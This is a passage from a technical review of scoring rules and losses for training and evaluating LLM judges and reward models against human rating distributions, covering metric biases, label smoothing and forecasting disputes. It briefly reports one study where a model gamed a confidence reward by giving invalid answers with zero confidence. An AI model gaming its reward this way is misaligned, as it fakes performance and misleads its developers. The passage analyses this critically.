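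The ranked probability score solves both problems by squaring the cumulative gaps. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, among losses that sum a power of the cumulative gaps, only the square has gradients that are correct on average.

A different bias appears when the report is also a sample, for example when a developer asks a judge for a rating several times and counts the answers. *On the Finite Sample Bias of Minimizing Expected Wasserstein Loss*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, analyzes this case. Two samples from the same distribution usually differ, and they differ more when the distribution is more spread out. A model can therefore lower its expected loss by spreading its answers slightly less than people do. With one answer from the judge and one from a rater, the expected distance in the 70% example is 0.7 − 0.4r, the same formula as for absolute error, so the expected loss is again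 lowest when the judge always gives the more common answer.

The workshop paper proves that the bias occurs for simple one-dimensional families, such as bell curves with an adjustable width, and proposes a correction that removes it when the model can represent the true distribution. This partly answers a question Bellemare and colleagues had left open, whether any practical unbiased procedure exists for the Wasserstein loss. A judge that outputs token probabilities doesn't need the correction, since a developer can use a proper score instead.

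### Jensen–Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is popular for comparing judges with people because it is symmetric and stays finite when a rating is missing from the histogram. It can be written as

JS(q, h) = H((q + h)/2) − ½H(q) − ½H(h),

where H is the entropy. The first term depends on the report and the histogram together, and it is not linear in the histogram. The proof for score divergences therefore doesn't apply. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues do not discuss this divergence, but a direct calculation shows that it fails.

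Take the response that 70% of people would call helpful, and suppose one person rates it. If r is the reported probability of yes, setting the derivative of the expected divergence to zero gives

0.7 ln((1 + r)/r) = 0.3 ln((2 − r)/(1 − r)).

The solution is r ≈ 0.82. The best report is about 74% with three raters and about 72% with five. Here the best report always overstates the majority's share, but the error shrinks quickly as raters are added.

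Many studies, including that of Lyu and colleagues, report the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of this divergence, which has a different best report.

| Raters | Any strictly proper score divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 70% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

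When a report nearly matches the histogram, the Jensen–Shannon distance grows in proportion to the gap between them, as an absolute error does, whereas the divergence grows with the square of the gap. The distance therefore favors reports that exactly equal a histogram the panel could produce. A panel of three, for example, can split 67–33 but not 70–30. The report that scores best under the distance is less certain than the truth with three raters and more certain with five, so we can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favors confident judges.

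The problem is at least as serious on the five-point scale. With one rater, the best report for the running example under the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives about 57% to rating 5 and 35% to rating 1. Ratings 2, 3 and 4 together get about 9%, although 30% of people would choose them. With three raters, the honest report has an expected Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.424. The report (1/3, 0, 0, 0, 2/3), which leaves out the three middle ratings, has a lower expected distance, 0.409.

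### What this means for rankings of judges

None of this shows that a particular published ranking is wrong. A ranking reverses only if the worse judge makes the kinds of errors that the distance favors and gains enough from them to offset its other mistakes. The table compares four reports for the running example by their expected Wasserstein distance.

| Report | One rater | Three raters | Whole population |
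|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.875 | 0.912 | 0 |
| (1/3, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.85 | 0.844 | 0.283 |
| 20% for every rating | 1.81 | 1.021 | 0.45 |
| Certainty of a 4 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With one rater, the ranking is exactly reversed. With three, the honest report scores much better than the last two and worse only than a report with a similar shape. Small panels are therefore most likely to give the wrong ranking when researchers compare two fairly good judges, which is also when they care most about the result.

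Because the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, the expected ranking of two judges cannot reverse if one is closer to the truth by more than twice the honest report's expected distance from the histogram. This guarantee is general but weak. In the example with three raters, the difference must exceed 1.82 on a scale whose maximum is 4. With a hundred raters, it must exceed only about 0.31. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the same inequality, but with three raters, twice the honest report's expected distance of 0.424 is more than the maximum possible distance of 0.83, so there is no guarantee.

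A Jensen–Shannon distance is also hard to interpret on its own. With three ratings, a distance of 0.4 may come from a bad judge or from a perfect judge of a divisive response. Small differences between distances are doubtful too. The dishonest report above beats the honest one by 0.015, and Lyu and colleagues found an average difference of 0.019 between RPS and cross-entropy training for their main judge. Their results on individual ratings, scored with RPS, don't have this weakness.

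The bias could matter in practice, as one comparison shows. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the Wasserstein distance between judges' predicted distributions and human ones, and compares these judges with deterministic judges that put all the probability on one answer. Predicting distributions helped match human scores on HelpSteer2 but helped little on MT-Bench, where some pairs have only one human judgment. On a set of HelpSteer2 preferences, the deterministic judges did better.

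When predictions are compared with a single human judgment, this distance gives a deterministic judge an advantage even over one that reports an honest distribution. That could explain part of the pattern, but probably not all. On the preference data, the judges' predicted variance also did not correlate with how much people disagreed, which suggests that the distributions were poor. Scoring the same predictions with a proper score would separate the two explanations without new ratings.

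The number of raters matters much more than the choice of distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with human opinion, using the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. Either distance is reasonable if hundreds of people answered each question, as in a typical opinion survey, but much riskier with a panel of three.

### The metrics of the Learning With Disagreements task

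In the Learning With Disagreements shared task, research teams compete to predict how people's judgments of a text will divide. Its first two editions scored the predicted distributions with cross-entropy, which is n-proper. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains why the third edition replaced cross-entropy with distances that are not n-proper.

| Dataset | Question | Answers | Annotators per item | Distance |
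|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Is the reply ironic? | Yes or no | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Manhattan |
| VariErr NLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Three labels, more than one allowed | Up to 6 | Manhattan |
| Sarcasm corpus | How sarcastic is the response? | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein |
| Paraphrases | Do two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | 4 | Wasserstein |

The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. The organizers cite a 2024 comparison by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that cross-entropy has "several counterintuitive properties" and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes-or-no tasks better. For the rating scales, the organizers chose the Wasserstein distance because it penalizes predicting a nearby rating less than predicting a distant one. They also value that a perfect match scores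 zero. After the competition, they judged the new metrics "intuitive and robust".

These are advantages for people who read a leaderboard. But for yes-or-no questions, the Manhattan distance is twice the Wasserstein distance, so it has the same best reports. If 10% of people would call a reply ironic and five of them annotate it, a team gets its best expected score by predicting that nobody would. If 30% would, the best prediction is 20%. The competition was meant to reward systems that recognize disagreement, but in these cases its metric rewards understating it.

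The team PromotionGo, which entered only the irony task, used the absolute difference as its training loss explicitly to match the evaluation metric, Manhattan distance. It tied for first place with a score of 0.428. The other winner scored 0.422, and a baseline that always gave the most frequent distribution scored 0.518. PromotionGo also enlarged its training data and averaged several models, so the result does not show how much the loss contributed. The leaderboard could not show whether its predictions were honest, since an honest system might have scored worse.

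The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's answer separately and then combined the answers into a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding individual annotators improves the predictions, and one of the teams found large gains from showing its model examples of each person's earlier answers. The metric may also have helped these teams, because counting one predicted answer from each of four people always gives a distribution that a panel of four could produce, and an absolute distance favors such reports.

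The organizers' choice is defensible if the target is the opinions of the annotators themselves rather than a wider population's. That could be the target here, since the same four people annotated every pair of questions in the paraphrase data, and every annotator in the test sets also appeared in the training data. A system that predicted all four exactly would then deserve its score of zero. But a system that is unsure what they will say still has to average over several possible histograms, and the Wasserstein distance again rewards the median at each cut point.

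The organizers did not have to give up the properties they wanted. The Brier divergence, which is the squared Euclidean distance, is also zero for a perfect match. So is the divergence of the ranked probability score, which takes the order of the ratings into account.

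## Choosing among strictly proper scores

Every strictly proper score gives the honest report the best expected score, but two such scores can rank a pair of dishonest reports differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two wrong forecasts of a bell curve, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast gets the better log score, while the narrow one does better on the continuous version of the ranked probability score (RPS).

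### Two dishonest reports

The same reversal can happen with ratings. In the running example, p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40). Report A swaps the shares of 4 and 5, giving (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.40, 0.15). Report B moves half the share of 1 to 5, giving (0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55). "Excess" below means a report's expected penalty minus that of the honest report.

| | Truth | Report A | Report B |
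|---|---|---|---|
| Excess RPS | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.09 |
| Excess cross-entropy | 0 | 0.245 | 0.081 |
| Excess Brier score | 0 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Mean rating | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.85 |
| Share giving 1 or 2 | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Share giving 5 | 40% | 15% | 55% |

A scores better under RPS because it misplaces 25% of the probability by only one step. B scores better under cross-entropy and the Brier score because it misplaces only 15%. That 15% is off by four steps, but distance doesn't affect either score.

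The right verdict depends on how the developer uses the report. If reinforcement learning uses the mean rating as its reward, A is better, with an error of 0.25 against 0.60. On a five-point scale, the error in the mean is at most twice the square root of the excess RPS. A is also better for flagging responses that many people would dislike, since it gets the share of 1s and 2s exactly right.

Report B is better for estimating how many people would give the top rating, or for simulating a panel by drawing ratings from the report. It is also better for compressing data and for betting in proportion to the reported probabilities, two uses that *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) connects to the log score. A code designed for report A would use 0.35 extra bits per rating, compared with 0.12 for a code designed for B.

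The RPS ranking also depends on treating all steps of the scale as equal. If the step from 4 to 5 counts more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the others, B has the lower excess. Du makes a similar point about wind forecasts. Cubing the wind speed to get wind power can change which forecast ranks first under the continuous RPS, but never changes the ranking under the log score.

### The dispute over football forecasts

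Football forecasters have argued for years about which score to use. A match has three ordered outcomes: a home win, a draw and an away win. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, Constantinou and Fenton reviewed nine studies of forecasting models and objected that the scores they used all ignored this order. When the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. Constantinou and Fenton therefore argued that if the home team wins, a score should penalize probability on a draw less than probability on an away win.

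Constantinou and Fenton supported this with five invented matches, each with a result and two forecasts. They argued that one forecast in each pair was clearly better. They then showed that RPS gave that forecast the better score in all five matches, and that none of the scores from the earlier studies did so in all five.

The fifth match is the most contentious. In the version that Wheatcroft (2019) analyzes in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, the home team wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton chose the first, although it gave the home win less probability. They imagined a gambler betting that the visitors won't win, for whom the first forecast is the better guide.

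RPS ranks the two forecasts as they do, but only narrowly, with scores of 0.195 and 0.200. Moving three percentage points in the first forecast from a draw to an away win reverses the ranking, so Wheatcroft calls their criterion somewhat arbitrary.

Wheatcroft mainly objects that one result cannot show which forecast was better. In the first invented match, one forecast gives a home win a probability of 100% and the other gives it 90%. The home team wins, so Constantinou and Fenton consider the 100% forecast better. But if the true probability was 90%, the 90% forecast was exactly right, and forecasting 100% in such matches will eventually fail badly.

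Wheatcroft also argues for locality, the property that a score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. A home win reveals almost nothing about how likely a draw was, so there is no basis for rewarding the probability a forecast gave to a draw. A gambler or anyone else who needs the probability that the visitors won't win should evaluate that yes-or-no forecast separately.

The last suggestion carries over well to reward models, since a developer who cares about the share of 1s and 2s can score that share directly. The argument for locality is weaker for ratings than for football, because a match happens only once but several people can rate the same response. Cross-entropy averaged over their ratings already uses all of them, but it ignores the distance between ratings. Whether that distance matters depends on how the report will be used, not on how much information the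 outcomes provide.

### What Wheatcroft's simulations show

Wheatcroft then tested how reliably each score identifies a perfect forecaster. For each match, the first simulation picked one forecast at random from an invented pair and drew the result from it. The perfect forecaster issued that forecast, and the imperfect one issued the other. A score succeeded if it gave the perfect forecaster the better average after n matches. The log score did best for nearly all values of n on the fifth pair, and RPS did clearly worst on the fourth, where the forecasts differ only in how they divide a 40% probability between a draw and an away win.

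The second simulation used more realistic probabilities, taken from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches by Wheatcroft's count. The imperfect forecaster issued the probabilities of a different match, chosen so that the average difference per outcome was at most 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points. At the two smallest limits, the log score succeeded most often, followed by the Brier score and then RPS. At the two largest, the log score still did significantly better in general, and the other two were about equal.

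Statistical theory predicts the log score's success here. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no method of choosing between them makes fewer errors on average than picking the one who gave the observed results more probability. That is the forecaster with the better log score.

In the running example, the same calculation shows that ranking the honest report above report A with 95% reliability takes about 21 ratings with the log score and 42 with RPS. Ranking it above report B takes about 74 with the log score and 90 with RPS. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the average score as normally distributed.

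So the log score uses scarce ratings efficiently when one candidate is honest. The simulations do not show how to rank A against B, and Wheatcroft leaves comparing imperfect forecasters largely to future work. The dispute continues in football forecasting, where *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites both sides and reports both scores.

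### Distance in medical grading

In *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, Galdran (2023) argues for RPS when predictions far from the true grade can do real harm. For example, calling a healthy patient severely ill is a worse mistake than choosing the grade in between.

Galdran trained networks to grade heart ultrasound images on a three-level scale and retinal photographs on a five-level scale. For each score, he ranked the test predictions, removed them step by step starting with the worst, and measured the accuracy of the rest by quadratic weighted kappa. A larger area under the resulting curve means that removing predictions in that score's order eliminated the harmful errors sooner. On the heart images, the area was 14.76 for RPS, 13.56 for the log score and 13.46 for the Brier score. On the retinal photographs, the figures were 17.81, 17.44 and 17.36.

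This test favors RPS because kappa also penalizes distant errors more heavily. It shows that RPS is good at finding predictions far from the recorded grade, which is useful in a clinic, but it doesn't show that a model with a lower RPS reports disagreement more accurately.

Galdran also found that RPS can, counterintuitively, give a higher penalty to a report that assigns more probability to the correct grade. If the middle of three grades is correct, the report (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) has a penalty of 0.09, averaged over the two cut points, while (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) has a penalty of 0.1025. The first report has the lower penalty because its errors are symmetric.

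Du describes a related problem. For a given forecast, the continuous RPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives that outcome almost no probability. The running example has two peaks, so it shows the effect clearly. These are the penalties for the honest report.

| Observed rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
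| RPS | 1.31 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 0.92 |

RPS is lower when a rater gives a 3 than when a rater gives a 5, even though eight times as many people would give a 5. RPS is still proper, because the honest report has the lowest average over all raters. But this is a reason not to judge individual predictions by their RPS against a single rating, which is what Galdran's sorting test does.

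To remove the preference for symmetry, Galdran proposes squaring the total of the absolute cumulative gaps instead of each gap separately. The new score is improper because this total is the Wasserstein distance to the observed rating, which is itself improper, and squaring it does not fix that. In the running example, the unique best report is (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0), which has the correct mean of 3.25 but describes a mediocre response that nobody loves or hates.

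Galdran's modified score slightly beat RPS in the sorting test, with an area of 14.95 against 17.86, so a score that hides disagreement can do well on this test. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites Galdran but uses the ordinary RPS, which is the safer choice.

### Five proper scores as training rewards

The choice of score also affects training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five strictly proper scores. The model read news summaries, reasoned about a yes-or-no question such as whether a candidate would win an election, and wrote a probability. The researchers used 7,076 questions with known outcomes for training, 27% of which had the answer yes, and another 965 for testing.

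The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The beta scores differ in where they penalize errors most. For any smooth proper score on a yes-or-no question, the slope of the expected penalty is

(r − p) · w(r),

where r is the reported probability, p is the true one and w is a weight that depends on the score. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. Beta(2,8) has the most weight near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) near 50%. The log score's weight is 1/(r(1 − r)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

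The table gives the results on the test questions. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
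| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved accuracy, and the trained models had similar Brier scores, except for the one trained with Beta(8,8). Calibration varied more. Beta(8,8) barely improved it, probably because this reward gives little weight to low probabilities and most of the events did not happen. The trained models generally used low probabilities much more often than the untrained one.

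Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the Brier reward no longer led. Both averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.740, and log training had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). Log training also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059).

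A statistical model of the forecasts showed a more stable difference. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and random variation. This could matter to a developer who averages several forecasts, because averaging reduces random variation but does not add information.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are only indirect evidence about ordinal ratings. With two outcomes, RPS and the Brier score are the same apart from a constant factor, so the experiment can't test whether accounting for the distance between ratings helps. Each event also happens only once, so there is no known distribution of opinion to compare the forecast with. The models also used different amounts of computation, with the Beta(8,8) model generating about seven times as much text as the spherical one.

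### Why the scores train differently

In Turtel and colleagues' method, the model makes eight forecasts for each question and learns from the difference between each forecast's reward and the group's average. Suppose the event happens and two of the forecasts are 1% and 10%. Their log rewards differ by 2.30 and their Brier rewards by 0.17. If the two forecasts are instead 50% and 59%, their log rewards differ by 0.17 and their Brier rewards by 0.08. The log reward therefore concentrates learning on confident mistakes much more than the Brier reward does.

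A judge that reports token probabilities learns differently, because training can follow the gradient of the loss directly. For a yes-or-no question, the softmax turns a raw score into the probability r, and r changes with the raw score at the rate r(1 − r). *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that this rate approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Multiplying it by the slope above gives the gradient for the raw score:

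- cross-entropy: r − p
- Brier score: 2r(1 − r)(r − p)

Cross-entropy's weight, 1/(r(1 − r)), exactly cancels the shrinking rate, while the Brier score has no factor that cancels it. The next table shows how the size of the gradient after one rating depends on the probability the judge gave to the answer the rater chose.

| Probability given to the observed answer | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
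| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The Brier and RPS gradients almost vanish when the judge is confidently wrong, which is when it has the most to learn. Suppose a judge reports (0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the rater gives a 5. The gradient that raises the logit for rating 5 is 0.99 with cross-entropy and 0.08 with RPS. Common optimizers rescale gradients, so the overall size matters less than these figures suggest, but confident mistakes still have less influence relative to mild ones than they do with cross-entropy. Even so, Lyu and colleagues found that their judges usually came closer to human histograms with RPS than with cross-entropy.

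The large gradients of cross-entropy have a drawback. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Reinhard Selten's criticism from 1998 that the log score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in a forecast. If 2% of people would give some rating and the judge reports 0.1%, the excess cross-entropy for that yes-or-no question is 0.041. That is twice the excess for reporting 50% when the truth is 60%. The Brier score penalizes the second error 28 times as much as the first.

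Cross-entropy is therefore the better choice if rare ratings matter, for example when a few people notice something dangerous in a response. It is riskier if rare ratings are mostly mistakes. If a rater reads the scale backward and gives an excellent response a 1, a judge that gave that rating a probability of 0.1% receives a cross-entropy penalty of 6.9, whereas RPS cannot exceed 4 on a five-point scale. Under any proper score, the best report still reflects such mistakes because they are part of the data, but a bounded score keeps a few of them from dominating training.

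Turtel and colleagues capped the log penalty at 6.9 by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. All probabilities below that level therefore receive the same penalty, which matters little on a rating scale.

A strictly proper score can also bias an imperfect model if it penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence. Some of their strictly proper rewards penalized overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others did the opposite. The models generally leaned toward the error that was penalized less. For a rating that 10% of people would give, cross-entropy penalizes a report of 5% about twice as much as a report of 15%, so a judge that can't be exact has an incentive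 to overstate rare ratings.

One well-known failure of the log score does not apply to judges. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained a model with a reward for correct answers plus a log reward for its stated confidence. The model learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence, so its confidence was perfectly accurate but it got no questions right. With a Brier reward instead, it answered 34.4% of the questions correctly. A judge cannot do the same, because it cannot choose what people think of a response.

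Developers can also combine scores. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) trained a judge with cross-entropy plus RPS, continually adjusting the weight on RPS so that both contributed about equally. Any positive combination of strictly proper scores is strictly proper, so only the honest report gets the best expected score. This does not hold for the sum of cross-entropy and the Wasserstein distance. The cross-entropy term keeps the gradient large when the judge is confidently wrong, and the RPS term penalizes probability more heavily the farther it is from the human's rating.

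The judge chose the correct level for 75.4% of test cases with new rating criteria, compared with 49.8% for an untrained judge built on the same language model. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, and accuracy does not show whether the probabilities were honest.

How a combined score ranks dishonest reports depends on the weights. In the running example, report B ranks above report A until RPS has about six times the weight of cross-entropy. Choosing weights so that the two scores contribute equally at the honest report would give RPS only about 1.5 times the weight of cross-entropy.

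## Label smoothing and distance-based targets

A developer can also account for the order of the ratings by changing the labels instead of the loss. If a rater gives a 5, the training target can put most of its probability on 5 and some on 4. *Label smoothing* is the general name for replacing an observed label with a distribution like this. Its oldest form spreads a small share of the probability equally over all the labels.

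Cross-entropy remains strictly proper, but it now rewards an honest report of the smoothed labels, which differ from the ratings people gave.

### What cross-entropy rewards after smoothing

Suppose that the developer replaces each rating k with a fixed distribution tₖ, which gives probability tₖ(i) to rating i. The expected loss is

−Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ tₖ(i) ln qᵢ = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln qᵢ, where sᵢ = Σₖ pₖtₖ(i).

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of the report relative to s, the population average of the smoothed labels, so s is the unique best report. With more raters or responses, a flexible model gets closer to s, not to p.

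With uniform smoothing of 0.1, each label keeps 90% of its probability and the other 10% is spread evenly over the five ratings, so sᵢ = 0.9pᵢ + 0.02. The running example becomes (0.29, 0.11, 0.065, 0.155, 0.38), a divergence from the truth of only about 0.003. Smoothing moves the report toward equal probabilities, whereas the majority-label term in the judge trained on rating histograms moves it toward the most common rating.

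### Spreading a label over nearby ratings

*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes DIST²Loss, which uses a target that depends on distance. When the label is k, the target gives rating i a probability proportional to exp(−d(i, k)/τ), where d is a distance chosen by the developer and the temperature τ controls how far the probability spreads.

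They derive the same target from reinforcement learning. It is the exact solution for a model that loses reward in proportion to its distance from the label and receives a bonus, weighted by τ, for varied answers. The developer's choice of the temperature τ therefore sets the spread, which would be the same even if every rater agreed.

The table shows the best report for the running example under several targets. The last column shows what the model should report for rating 5 when everyone gives a 5.

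| Training target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unanimous 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Uniform smoothing of 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.38 | 92% |
| Absolute distance, τ = 1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 64% |
| Squared distance, τ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 72% |
| Squared distance, mixed with cross-entropy | 0.294 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.155 | 0.393 | 97% |

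Absolute distance distorts the report most. The reported share of raters at the two extremes falls from 70% to 51%, and the reported share giving a 3 more than doubles. When every rater gives a 5, the report is (0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23, 0.64). Under ordinary training, that would be the honest report for a population that really was divided that way, so someone who sees only the report cannot distinguish the two cases.

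Chung and colleagues do not use the distance-based target alone. They add its divergence to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. As with the majority-label term, the two targets combine into one, so the best report is

(p + 0.1s)/1.1,

which is ten parts true distribution and one part smoothed distribution. This is the last row of the table. Its divergence from the truth is about 0.0004, less than a seventh of what uniform smoothing produces. At the published weight, then, DIST²Loss is nearly honest. With a weight of 1, a unanimous 5 would come out as 86%.

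### The reward-modeling experiment

Chung and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including robot control and image generation. For reward modeling, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 21,000 responses from HelpSteer2. The model learned to write an overall score from 0 to 20, the sum of scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used squared distance with τ = 1.

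To compare two responses, they averaged the possible overall scores for each response, weighted by the model's probabilities, and chose the one with the higher average. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known, and on MT-Bench.

| Test | Cross-entropy alone | With DIST²Loss |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 89.1 | 95.0 |
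| RewardBench: hard chat | 49.3 | 69.1 |
| RewardBench: safety | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench: average | 75.3 | 85.3 |
| MT-Bench | 87.3 | 88.1 |

A gain of ten points is large for a change in the loss function. The researchers also assigned random distances between the scores to test whether any smoothing would produce the same gain. Accuracy was then only 76.0%, which suggests that the order of the scores mattered.

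The size of the gain is much less certain. The figures in Chung and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that the method is robust to the weight on the distance term and that accuracy falls only when the weight becomes too small.

| Weight on the distance term | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |

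Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 removes three quarters of the gain. Either the method is sensitive to this setting or results vary a lot between training runs. The researchers say they lacked the resources for extensive repetition and that their results come from "single or limited runs". Every positive weight tested beat plain cross-entropy, so the method probably helps, but perhaps by closer to five points than ten.

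A smaller experiment compared the distance-based target with uniform smoothing on a task where a language model predicted points on a straight line. The average error was 0.092 with the distance-based target, 0.099 with uniform smoothing of 0.1, and 0.113 with cross-entropy alone. Chung and colleagues describe the difference between the first two as a wide margin, but the standard deviation across ten random seeds was about 0.016, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

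None of these tests measured whether the probabilities matched people's ratings. Accuracy depended only on the average score, which smoothing barely affects. Under squared distance on a five-point scale, the smoothed report has the same mean as the true distribution would if the ratings were renumbered 1.29, 2.02, 3, 3.98 and 4.71. In the running example, the mean falls only from 3.25 to 3.22, even though the reported probability of a 5 falls from 40% to 32%. A reward model can therefore rank responses well while misreporting how people's ratings are distributed. The individual ratings in HelpSteer2 would have allowed a direct check of the probabilities.

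Chung and colleagues accept that, in theory, the advantage of DIST²Loss would shrink with unlimited data and computing power, but they argue that real training has limited data, where a built-in assumption about distance helps. That is a fair defense of the method for ranking. For honest reports, the advantage would eventually reverse with more data, because plain cross-entropy would converge on p and DIST²Loss would not. At a weight of 0.1, though, the remaining error is so small that most developers would never have enough data to notice it.

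### When digits make small errors large

The distortion can matter more when the model writes a number one digit at a time. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested DIST²Loss with its default settings on 100 tasks of predicting a number from tabular data. The model wrote each number as eight binary digits, and the final answer for each case was the mean or median of 128 sampled predictions.

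With the median, DIST²Loss barely changed the average R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain), which went from 0.612 to 0.610. With the mean, it lowered the average R² from 0.637 to 0.468.

The formula for the best report probably explains this. The two binary digits are one step apart, so the distance-based target gives the wrong digit a probability of 27%, which mixing reduces to 2.4%. Even a model that has learned the answer should therefore get the first digit wrong in 2.4% of its predictions, and each such error moves the number by half the range. These rare errors affect the mean but not the median.

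This problem doesn't arise when a judge writes its rating as a single token, but it may when a judge scores responses from 0 to 100 digit by digit, since changing 49 to 59 moves the first digit by one step and the score by ten points.

### Undoing the smoothing

A developer who knows how the labels were smoothed can sometimes recover p from the report. To reverse uniform smoothing of 0.1, the developer subtracts 0.02 from each reported share and divides by 0.9. This gives back (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40) exactly and enlarges any error in the report by only about 11%.

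More generally, the smoothed shares are weighted sums of the true ones, so recovering p means solving five linear equations. The solution is unique if different true distributions always produce different smoothed ones. Both distance-based targets in the table meet this condition at any positive temperature. Smoothing that gives ratings 1 and 2 the same target does not, because the report then doesn't show how raters divided between them.

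A unique solution can still be useless in practice. With absolute distance and τ = 1, the recovered share for rating 3 is

2.63q₃ − 0.85(q₂ + q₄).

Correcting the exact smoothed report recovers the right share, 5%. But if the model reports 11% for rating 3 instead of 13.3%, with the shares for 2 and 4 unchanged, the recovered share is about −1%. Real models often make errors of this size, so strong distance-based smoothing is reversible in theory but not in practice. Mixing with cross-entropy at a weight of 0.1 makes the correction safer and less necessary.

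### Targeted smoothing in DPRM

DPRM, the reward model trained with optimal transport, smooths only targets that put all the probability on one category. If everyone finds a response helpful and harmless, the target (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the second category is "neutral, harmless". Li and colleagues argue that ordinary smoothing would give some probability to the harmful categories, and they prove that their version introduces less bias.

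The proof measures bias by DPRM's transport distance. Moving 0.001 of probability to the nearest category gives a bias of 0.0005, while spreading it evenly over the other five gives 0.0022. Both versions misplace the same total probability, but the targeted version has the larger squared error (2.0 millionths against 1.2) because it moves all of the 0.001 to one category. Transport distance is still a reasonable choice for a model that supplies only an expected reward to reinforcement learning.

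Li and colleagues describe the second category as the next most likely one, but when a target is completely certain, all the other categories have a probability of zero. Their proof instead uses the closest category. For a response that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless, that is "helpful, harmful", because both have a reward of −1. Applied literally, this second rule would mark a harmless response as slightly harmful, which is what the researchers wanted to prevent, and their measure would show no bias.

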